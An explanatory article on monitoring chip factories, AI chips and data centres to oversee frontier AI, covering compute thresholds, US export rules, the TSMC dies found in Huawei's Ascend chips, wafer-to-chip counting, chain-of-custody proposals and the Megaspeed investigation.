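# Monitoring chip factories, AI chips and data centres as a means of overseeing frontier AI

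## Why hardware is proposed as a place to oversee frontier AI

In AI governance, hardware monitoring means tracking which factories make the specialised chips used to train and run advanced AI systems, who buys the chips, which buildings house them and how much computing each building can do. It is usually aimed at frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Training such a model takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and serving it to millions of users takes many more. In this field, *compute* means computing power or the hardware that supplies it, and *compute governance* means rules that work through either.

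Governments already intervene in the chip industry, mostly for reasons of trade and security. The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China, and both the United States and the European Union subsidise chip factories. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using computing hardware to oversee AI itself. The paper, by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argues that hardware is the easiest input to an AI system for an outsider to see, count and withhold. It bases this claim on physical facts about how chips are made.

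### From lithography machine to data centre

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for multiplying and adding very large arrays of numbers, many at a time. Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU are examples. The companies behind these chips mostly design them and have other companies manufacture them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei supply the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power.

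Chip manufacture starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can produce it. Inside each machine, lasers vaporise drops of tin 50,000 times a second (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026, *Chip machine maker ASML booms amid supply crunch*). A machine costs about $200 million (The Business Times, *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*). ASML shipped 48 of them in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*), so a monitor would have few machines to track at this stage of the supply chain.

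ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, but some advanced chips can be made without them. Older deep-ultraviolet machines can make 7-nanometre-generation chips if the factory prints the difficult layers in several passes. This takes up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine for EUV, but the Chinese manufacturer SMIC used this method to make a Huawei phone processor.

The machines go to foundries, or fabs, which make chips to other companies' designs. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC in Taiwan controls about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. Each finished wafer yields many dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A die is useless for AI without memory that can supply it with data fast enough, and three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used for this. An H100 holds one logic die and five stacks of HBM, according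 to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. TSMC joins the die and memory by setting them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

Counting advanced packages or memory stacks would come much closer to counting AI chips than counting wafers would. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones, PCs and networking gear use the same wafers, so an inspector who counted wafers at TSMC would mostly be counting phone and computer chips. The same four companies used roughly 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging and, by late 2025, almost all of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

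Supply at both of those bottlenecks is becoming somewhat less concentrated. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) reports that overflow packaging orders are going to SPIL, Amkor and Intel. In memory, China's CXMT has become the fourth-largest maker of ordinary DRAM, and analysts cited in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) are watching how much CXMT will spend on HBM next.

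The finished chips go into servers, eight in each of Nvidia's standard H100 systems, and operators connect thousands of servers in a data centre. Ownership of the chips is less concentrated than their manufacture, but Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### The units

FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step, and a total in FLOP gives the size of a training run. FLOP/s, operations per second, gives the speed of a chip or a site. A 2023 American executive order used both measures. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) mistakenly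 gives the European Union's threshold of 10^25 total operations as a number of operations per second, a speed that would require about ten billion H100 chips.

An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, near enough 10^15. Suppose a developer runs 32,000 of them for 90 days. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose also that they achieve 40% of their rated speed. Then:

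- 32,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 = 1.28 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- 90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7.8 × 10^6 seconds
- 1.28 × 10^19 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

Half as many chips running for twice as long reach the same total, which is why nobody can read the size of a training run off the size of a building. The run above would occupy 4,000 eight-chip servers drawing some 41 megawatts, before networking, storage and cooling. At the rental price that Sastry and colleagues use, $5.60 per chip-hour, it would cost about $390 million. (They themselves say that 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, but their arithmetic is for a run of 2 × 10^25, their figure for GPT-4, so the floor is a low one.)

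Companies own mixtures of chips, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the number of H100s that would match a given stock in speed. Epoch AI calculates it from each chip's highest rated 8-bit speed. By January 2026 the world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The unit does not account for memory or networking, so two sites with equal figures can be suited to quite different tasks.

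American export officials rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure used in the chip controls they revised in 2023 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, Federal Register). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so a chip does not score higher merely by working with shorter numbers. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) applies this formula to the rule's thresholds. For example, 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second give a TPP of 2,400. An H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16, or 15,840. This fits the Institute for Progress's statement that the chip exceeds the export threshold almost tenfold, assuming the threshold is the 2023 rule's lowest, 1,600. Exporters applying for a licence must add up the TPP of every chip in the order, according to the copy of the regulation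 at CustomsMobile.

### Five premises

Sastry and colleagues argue from five premises, one about why compute matters and four about why a government could act on it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists for states, builds on the same five.

Frontier developers need large and growing amounts of compute. The amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years, while the computing that a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Companies made up the difference by buying more chips. They kept paying because performance improves smoothly and predictably as compute grows, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some AI work needs far less compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23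 operations to train, and one research team stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 with a single chip and $200. Each year, better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The need for large amounts of compute therefore applies mainly to the most capable general models of the moment.

Large concentrations of compute are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and its building can cover several football fields and needs permits and a grid connection. An owner could still hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial plant, at extra cost. A more common problem is telling which large data centres are used for AI, since most hold general-purpose computers.

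Compute is also excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it. Whoever has the chip can unplug it, and while one customer uses it no one else can. Published data and algorithms can't be controlled this way. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

That compute is quantifiable follows from the arithmetic above: chips have specifications, and people can count them.

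The last premise is that the supply chain is concentrated. This makes the other premises easier to use, because a monitor can begin with a handful of firms. It is also the least permanent of the five. Cutting a country off from chips gives it a reason to build its own supply chain, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the supply chain may stay concentrated for about as long as it would take to develop metering devices inside chips and spread them through the world's stock, roughly five and a half to eight years on the estimates he cites. Simply counting chips requires no new chip design, so it could start sooner.

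Sastry and colleagues rated compute against the other things that a government might watch:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Finished models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

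These are the judgements of people who favour the idea, not measurements. The column on finished models still explains most of the interest in hardware. Few companies can make a frontier model, but the finished model is a file that a thief can copy or a company can publish, and a single copy runs on few enough chips to escape notice. A regulator who waits for deployment may have nothing large left to look for. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew the opposite conclusion in 2023, writing in a passage that Sastry and colleagues quote that nuclear weapons were physical and countable, whereas AI develops in people's minds and in laboratories. Both points can be true, because this kind of oversight does not reach ideas, but the machines that turn them into frontier models have so far been large and physical.

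### What there is to know, and who wants to know it

Discussions of compute governance often conflate four things: knowing what hardware exists, knowing who holds it, knowing what its users do with it, and restricting it.

Factory output and sales show how many AI chips exist, but not who holds them. Sastry and colleagues suggest tracking this with an international registry, in which makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of an AI chip and auditors would check the records. Even a perfect registry of owners would miss some of the most important users. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both companies own very little of that hardware and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

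Establishing what users do with the chips is even harder. Cloud companies know their customers and bill them for chip-hours, so their records can at least rule out a very large training run. Electricity use is less informative. Ansari points out that power draw alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Classifiers using fuller data about networks and processors have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but the users were cooperative. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers trying to disguise their work.

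Restricting hardware is different from monitoring it, and governments can do either without the other. Export controls forbid certain sales but, as Ansari notes, provide no way to check where a chip goes afterwards or who uses it. A registry can provide that information but does not by itself stop anyone from doing anything.

How good the information must be depends on who uses it. Epoch AI already publishes rough estimates based on company disclosures, financial filings and analysts' figures. It puts Google DeepMind's compute at between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and its separate data on chip components leave out Huawei, among others. These estimates are good enough to follow a trend but far too imprecise to enforce a limit. A single government can get better information within its borders by ordering companies to report, as the 2023 US executive order did until President Trump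 revoked it in January 2025.

Other governments are the hardest to convince, because they will not take a rival's word. Sastry and colleagues cite the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created pressure for a larger American programme. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, verification between states can catch violations of an agreement, deter them, and let states that comply prove it.

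Any such arrangement starts from a declaration, in which a company or state says what hardware it makes, holds or runs. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a company declares 50,000 chips in one building, an inspector can confirm that the declaration is correct by counting them. The count would not show that the declaration is complete, because the company may have a second building that it never mentioned.

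Checking that declarations are complete requires outside evidence, which the narrow chip supply chain can provide. If a monitor knows how many chips the factories made, and all holders together declare fewer, then some chips are missing. This comparison is only as reliable as the factories' own figures. Sastry and colleagues think an unregistered factory making "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art is very unlikely, because such a factory is so difficult to build. A known factory might under-report, so they suggest putting instruments on the production line and examining the factory's purchases of materials. By contrast, the European, American and British arrangements that Ansari reviews all relied on developers' own figures for training compute. None had an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

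### Objections of principle

Even if all of this worked, some critics would object that so much of life passes through computers that a state which monitors computing may end up monitoring people. Sastry and colleagues reply that oversight can be limited to AI chips for data centres, which made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. No private individual rents $100 million worth of computing, and cloud companies could check their largest customers from chip-hours and chip types without opening anyone's data. This is a good defence of a chip registry but a weaker one of monitoring what the chips are doing, and they warn that careless versions of such monitoring could be disastrous for privacy. Data-centre chips may also become harder to distinguish from consumer chips as gaming processors improve.

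Monitoring could also expose trade secrets. AI companies keep their training compute confidential because competitors could use it to work out what an equal model would cost. A regulator that gathered these figures from every company would be an obvious target for spies, and its staff might later take jobs with the firms they had overseen. The problem is worse between states, because even a site's location may be secret. The proposed remedy is to reveal less, ideally only whether a computation followed the rules. Nuclear inspectors have worked on comparable devices, which confirm a fact about a warhead without revealing its design. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert opinion on an equivalent for AI chips ranges from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Bernabei and colleagues propose that chips record only a few items, such as whether a run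 passes a threshold or snapshots of the model's weights. But the weights are the model, so handing over snapshots would reveal what most needs protecting.

Monitoring also concentrates power in whoever does it. Large firms might influence the rules to keep out small ones. A government could abuse a remote off-switch, and a hacker could take control of it. Sastry and colleagues propose the usual safeguards of administrative law, including judicial review, public reports, protection for whistleblowers and limits on what a regulator may ask for. They also want the rules reviewed at least once a year. The danger is greatest with restriction, where an official can shut down somebody's work. It is much smaller with a count of chips, though a secret count would still give whoever holds it detailed knowledge of an important industry.

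A monitor also needs the legal right to demand information. Bernabei and colleagues cite the 2016 dispute in which the FBI insisted that Apple give it access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found a private contractor to break into the phone before a court heard the case, so the question of what the state may compel stayed open. The comparison is loose for a registry, which would collect serial numbers and addresses rather than the contents of a phone, but it fits better for devices that report from inside a chip. Bernabei and colleagues are encouraged that the largest American AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for an international body to verify compute, but such voluntary support gives a regulator no authority over a company that changes its mind.

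Authority to oversee AI across borders has to come from agreement between countries, and those still building an AI industry may suspect the motives of those that already have one. France's AI Commission complained that the 2023 American order would reinforce American dominance by slowing development elsewhere. According to Bernabei and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency took eleven years to get from the first American proposals in 1946 to a statute in force.

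## Chip factories and the TSMC dies that reached Huawei

TSMC stopped all shipments to Huawei on 15 September 2020 to comply with new American export rules. Four years later, a Canadian research firm opened one of Huawei's best AI chips and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC appears to have made the die for a different Chinese company, Sophgo, which was not under the American restrictions that applied to Huawei. Even an accurate count of the dies TSMC made might not have shown who would end up with them.

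### From Sophgo's order to Huawei's chips

The Canadian firm TechInsights takes chips apart and sells its findings. It released its analysis of Huawei's Ascend 910B on 9 October 2024, according to TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*. Two weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) made the finding of a TSMC chip in the 910B widely known, citing people familiar with the teardown. TechInsights (2025) has since confirmed that it examined the 910B's die and packaging.

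TSMC notified the Taiwanese and US governments and stopped supplying Sophgo, a chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. Reuters sources cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024) said Sophgo had ordered chips identical to the one in Huawei's 910B. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei in a statement reported by Clarke in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. The public evidence is therefore the match between the chip in the 910B and Sophgo's order, and none of these accounts traces the dies from one company to the other.

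It is also unclear how many dies Huawei got. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* relays an estimate of two million, obtained through shell companies. Notebookcheck's estimate is higher, at enough dies for nearly three million Ascend chips. TSMC's order books would show the number, but outsiders have had to guess. The number of finished chips also depends on how many dies go into each. If Huawei puts two in each, two million dies would make one million chips. Tom's Hardware disputes the report it relays on this point and says that Huawei's later Ascend 910C has only one compute die.

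TechInsights reportedly found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, and specialists who later opened a 910C found another, packaged with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Notebookcheck. TSMC replied that the 910C's die was the same one the specialists had analysed in October 2024, not a more recent product. If so, Huawei was still using up a stockpile after the supply had stopped. The teardowns contradict Tom's Hardware's claim that TSMC's dies went only into the original Ascend 910 and that the Chinese foundry SMIC made the dies in the 910B and 910C.

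The Commerce Department at first said only that it knew of reports of possible violations, according to Chinascope. In January 2025 its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a new rule for foundries. It also added 16 companies to the Entity List, the American register of companies that need a licence to receive controlled goods. Fourteen were listed under China and two under Singapore. Notebookcheck reports that TSMC was also fined $1 billion, but the other accounts of the case do not mention this.

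A private firm exposed the diversion by taking apart a finished Huawei product. A teardown provides strong evidence because the die itself is hard to dispute, but the evidence comes late. By the time a laboratory can buy the product, the foundry may have shipped the whole order.

### What a foundry can know about its customer

A foundry prints the chip's layout, so it knows the die's area and the manufacturing process. It also knows how many wafers it started and shipped. It can estimate the die's transistor count by multiplying the area by the number of transistors that the process fits into a square millimetre.

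The foundry knows much less about how fast the finished chip will be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), explains that a chip's performance is hard to work out from its design file, and that the customer's contract may forbid the foundry to analyse it at all. The foundry then has to rely on the customer's own statement, and a customer who wants to evade the controls will understate the speed.

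Earlier American guidance treated the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign, and the foundry had to look into any such order before going ahead. The bureau later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the controlled performance level, so the guidance didn't help with orders just below that transistor threshold.

Packaging makes the problem worse. If a process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres has about 27 billion, which looks harmless. But if the customer sends the dies to another company, which puts two of them in one package and adds memory, the product has about 54 billion. A foundry that never sees the package cannot discover this from its own production line.

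The customer's identity is even harder to establish, because a wafer doesn't show who owns the company that ordered it or where that company will sell the dies. The bureau says it has seen persistent attempts to get round the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. A foundry can investigate these only through ordinary compliance checks of ownership records, addresses and shipping papers, and by questioning the customer.

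### The presumption of January 2025

The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof by requiring a foundry or packaging firm to presume that any advanced logic chip it wanted to export was a controlled AI chip meant for a data centre. A chip counted as advanced if it was made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or if its transistors were not flat. This definition covers phone processors as well as AI chips. The bureau chose this test because a foundry can check its own process immediately but has to rely on someone else's word for a chip's performance.

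Unless somebody rebutted the presumption, the chip needed a licence for any destination in the world. There were three ways to rebut it.

One was to have a designer that the American government trusted. The bureau published a list of 33 *approved* designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and Taiwan's MediaTek. It also created a looser category of *authorized* designers, which had to be headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries that cooperate on export controls, and could not have a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. These companies had to give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry passed on to the bureau. From 13 April 2026 they also had to have applied for approved status, and each application kept them authorized for only 180 days.

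Another was for the foundry to package the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and attest that the package contained fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Counting the transistors in the whole package closes the gap in the two-die example, because the foundry knows how many dies it put in.

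An approved packaging firm could make the same attestation instead. The first list had 24 of these, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC.

Foundries also had to report every quarter on the controlled chips, actual or presumed, that they made for authorized designers. Each report listed the designer, the products and the quantity sold, and included a vetting form with questions such as whether a freight company was listed as the final destination or whether anyone seemed to be paying too much. A "yes" that the foundry could not explain was a warning sign it had to investigate before going ahead. The first reports were due by 31 May 2025. The bureau put the duty on foundries because there are so few of them.

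However, a government could learn little from these reports about how many AI chips have been made, even if every report were accurate. They cover authorized designers but not approved ones, which excludes Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the designers of most of the world's AI chips. The rule was written to catch future cases like Sophgo's.

### What changed in November 2026

The January rule still let a company in China use TSMC's advanced processes if its chip was small enough. TSMC could check the computing power and other characteristics of certain Chinese designs to see whether they fell outside the controls, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Other orders went through independent packaging firms, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026). A source told Reuters that some Chinese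 AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process, in this way or another, until 19 November 2026, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on that date. Most of it concerns data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also stops foundries and packaging firms from using the two attestation routes when the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in a country for which advanced chips need a licence. Those countries now include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as well as China. The National Law Review (2026) advises foundries to screen their customers again for both the designer's location and the parent's, since a designer in a permitted country may have a parent in a restricted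 one.

| Basis for rebutting the presumption | January 2025 rule | From 19 November 2026, for designers in or owned from the affected countries |
|---|---|---|
| Designer is approved | Accepted | Accepted, but companies based in or owned from China cannot be approved |
| Designer is authorized | Accepted | Accepted, but only for designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain cooperating countries |
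| Foundry packages the chip and attests to its transistor count | Accepted | Closed |
| Approved packaging firm attests to the transistor count | Accepted | Closed |

Another provision affects companies with no connection to China. Foundries and packaging firms now need a licence to transfer a controlled AI chip to any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorized. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli companies face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status, because Israel is not among the countries whose designers can be authorized. None of the 33 companies on the original approved list has its headquarters in Israel. Even an Israeli start-up with a good record therefore needs a licence or a place on the list if it has its AI chip made at TSMC.

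Two people told Reuters that TSMC had told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer got an American licence. Chinese designers can generally still use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips don't need high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC also wants closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Europe, Japan or the United States. In public, TSMC said only that it would comply with the rules.

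The change also affected phone chips. The Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some deliveries of them while seeking licences, which it expected Washington to grant after a delay. Nikkei Asia found that TSMC was also holding shipments for some designers outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. That article presents the presumption about 16- and 14-nanometre chips as new, but the presumption dates from January 2025. The new part is that many designers can no longer rebut it by having somebody count the transistors. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports concern in South Korea that Samsung's foundry and the country's packaging firms will suffer from the change, which it says was meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies in third countries.

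For the affected designers, American officials now check who designed a chip instead of measuring the chip itself. That makes some sense after Sophgo, where the problem was the customer. But front companies are set up to conceal who owns them. One with a real office in an approved region and a well-hidden Chinese backer could still present itself as an authorized designer, and the foundry would again depend on the company's paperwork. The company would at least have to apply to the bureau for approval, which would give officials a chance to examine it themselves.

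### Counting chips from wafers

An export rule can exempt trusted companies, but an international body overseeing frontier AI would have to count those companies' chips too, since American companies own most of the relevant hardware. The body could take measurements at four points.

*Wafers started* is the earliest figure and sets an upper limit on those that follow, but most of the advanced wafers are for phones and computers. *Dies passed* is the number of pieces of a given design that work when tested. *Packages finished* comes closest to the number of AI chips. *Memory stacks delivered* comes from other companies' records, so it can be used to check the other figures.

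Suppose that a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month, all for one AI chip with a large die of 800 square millimetres. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 88 such dies. Some of that is lost, because rectangles do not fit neatly round the edge of a circle. A common approximation for a wafer of radius *r* and a die of area *A* is:

dies per wafer ≈ π*r*²/*A* − 2π*r*/√(2*A*) ≈ 88 − 24 = 64

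The fab therefore prints about 640,000 dies a month. The yield is the share of these that work, and it is especially sensitive to defects when dies are large. In the simplest model, the share of perfect dies is e^(−*AD*), where *A* is now the area in square centimetres and *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre. With *D* at 0.05, 67% of these large dies are perfect. If *D* doubles to 0.10, the share falls to 45%. For a phone chip of one square centimetre, the same change would lower it only from 95% to 90%. Designers also sell some imperfect dies with the faulty parts switched off, so the usable yield is higher than the formula suggests, though outsiders don't know by how much.

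The yields in this table are assumptions for the sake of the example:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies printed a month | 640,000 | 640,000 | 640,000 |
| Share of dies that are usable | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Usable dies | 320,000 | 416,000 | 512,000 |
| Share that survive packaging | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Finished AI chips a month | 288,000 | 395,000 | 502,000 |

An inspector who knew the exact number of wafers but had to guess the yields could only estimate that the fab made between 3.5 million and 6 million chips a year. If each chip matched an H100, the gap would be about a sixth of the world's stock in January 2026. Even an error of five percentage points in die yield would change the count by 32,000 dies a month, which is the number of H100s the earlier example needed for a training run of 10^26 operations.

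Counting dies after testing removes the largest source of uncertainty, and counting finished packages removes the other. Memory deliveries then provide a check. If each chip uses five stacks, as an H100 does, the middle case requires about 1.98 million stacks a month. If the memory makers report delivering 2.2 million, the extra stacks could be in a warehouse, ruined in packaging, or inside some 45,000 undeclared chips. An inspector can't tell which from the count alone, but can see how many stacks somebody has to account for.

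Any comparison of wafers started with chips finished also has to allow for production time. An advanced wafer spends about three months in the factory, so chips packaged this month come from wafers started months earlier. While a fab is expanding, comparing the two totals for the same month would make chips still on the production line look missing.

This arithmetic would not have caught Sophgo, because the false information was about where the dies were going. If its dies were as large as the ones in this example, making two million of them would have taken about 48,000 wafers at the middle yield. TSMC could have declared all of those wafers and dies, and an inspector's count would have matched.

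### Following the dies out of the factory

Oversight therefore needs both a count and a chain of custody, which is a record of who holds each item at each step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how governments that distrust each other could keep such a record for AI chips. They would first locate each chip, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the fab, and then track it with security cameras or tamper-resistant features on the chip.

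They prefer following chips to searching for secret data centres because the chip supply chain remains narrow, while hidden sites may be hard to find and better distributed training could let many small sites work together as one large one. They also suggest interviews and whistleblower programmes, which can test claims about chip production without new technology and may be more useful than another camera if, for example, an engineer knows about an unrecorded production run.

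*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international oversight. Seven call for a registry of where chips are and six for tracking production, but only three include factory inspections. Of the six that would track production, only two would also inspect the factories. The other four would need another way to check the producers' figures.

Koopmanschap and Barten would track each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. This would mean combining records that different companies now keep separately. The foundry would record which wafer a die came from and whether it passed its test. The packaging firm would record which dies went into which numbered chip, and the buyer would confirm where the chip was installed. At each handover, the sender and the receiver would both report the quantity,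 so neither could lose part of a shipment without contradicting the other's report.

Such a record would have made the Sophgo scheme much harder. The entries up to delivery to the customer would have looked fine, but for the installation entries Sophgo would have had to show two million dies in its own chips, running somewhere an inspector could visit. It could have forged some of those entries, but it would have had difficulty producing the chips for an inspection.

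Inspectors need to track dies that fail their tests as carefully as those that pass, because a worker could record a good die as scrap and smuggle it out of the factory. To rule this out, inspectors would have to test a sample of the rejects or watch the factory destroy them.

Trade secrets are a serious obstacle here. A foundry's yield on a new process reveals its costs and how well its engineers are doing, which rivals would want to know. Anyone who knows how many dies were made and how many passed can calculate that yield. Showing the inspector only the good dies would protect the secret but leave the scrap unchecked. Customers have secrets too, and the contracts that stop foundries from analysing their designs would presumably also keep out an inspector.

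One compromise would be for a sealed system inside the factory to check the counts of dies printed, passed and destroyed, and report only whether they add up. Cameras could cover exits and scrap bins without showing the machines. Governments would have to agree on who builds the sealed system and who may open it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge a regime of tracking, export restrictions and control over fabs to be technically sufficient today, but their analysis excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Scher and Thiergart expect monitoring to be politically difficult because of the access it requires, but easier if fewer countries hold the chips.

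The American rules show that a government can obtain customer names and quantities from foundries abroad. Washington has this leverage because advanced fabs depend on American technology. An international body would start without it and would need access from the governments of the countries where the fabs are.

### Undeclared factories

Records that start at the factory can't track chips from a factory that nobody knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten think that no covert fab could produce frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to keep secret, and they expect this to hold for the next few years. They give no numerical estimate, but they agree with Sastry and colleagues on "ghost chips". The fab's machines, engineers and materials would also leave traces outside the building.

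A monitor who watched only EUV machines would miss SMIC's 7-nanometre chips. SMIC's factories are publicly known, but outsiders have no reliable figure for their output. Under-reporting by a known fab is a more realistic worry than a hidden fab, because the owner already has the machines and staff and only needs to leave some wafers out of its records.

If dangerous systems came to need much less computing power, simpler and smaller fabs might be enough, and somebody could perhaps build one in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become the harder problem first, because a violator's data centre would be smaller and easier to hide than the fab that supplied it. They also propose tracking chip-making machines, so that a monitor could notice a factory being equipped before it produced any chips.

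## Tracking chips after sale, from Megaspeed to Nvidia's location checks

Nvidia knows which company bought a chip from it, but the buyer is often not the company that will run it. The buyer may be a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Gigabyte. Server builders sell some of their machines through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out who is responsible at each stage. A chip maker or server builder is liable for a reseller's diversion of chips to a forbidden place or user only if it knew what the reseller intended. Exporters must look into warning signs and may not deliberately avoid information. American export law also covers foreign resellers, but officials can hardly trace a chip through a foreign company's books without that country's help.

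After a sale, a chip's owner can move it, resell it or rent out its computing power, and no public register records any of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security holds licence applications and export filings, which show how much a customer has received over the years but not what is in its building today. Most buyers don't have to keep an inventory for the bureau, but a class of pre-approved data centres must log their stock and report twice a year. Importing countries can know even less. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Malaysia's trade minister told parliament in December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

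### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road, according to Shilov in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By mid-2024 its head, Alice Huang, had committed to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips over the following year.

Bloomberg, quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), reported that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 chips does not prove smuggling, because some could have been in storage or in transit. Epoch AI's own model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

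The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). In June, federal agents visited the company and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The case is now a criminal investigation led by the Justice Department. The New York Times has since reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the company was put on the "no sell" list. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had permitted its shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

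Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Wallstreet-online's *Nvidia-Affäre* (2026) reports that the company hired an American law firm in November 2026 to take a full inventory of its chips. Such an inventory could have settled much of the argument a year earlier, if the inspector had been free to open every box.

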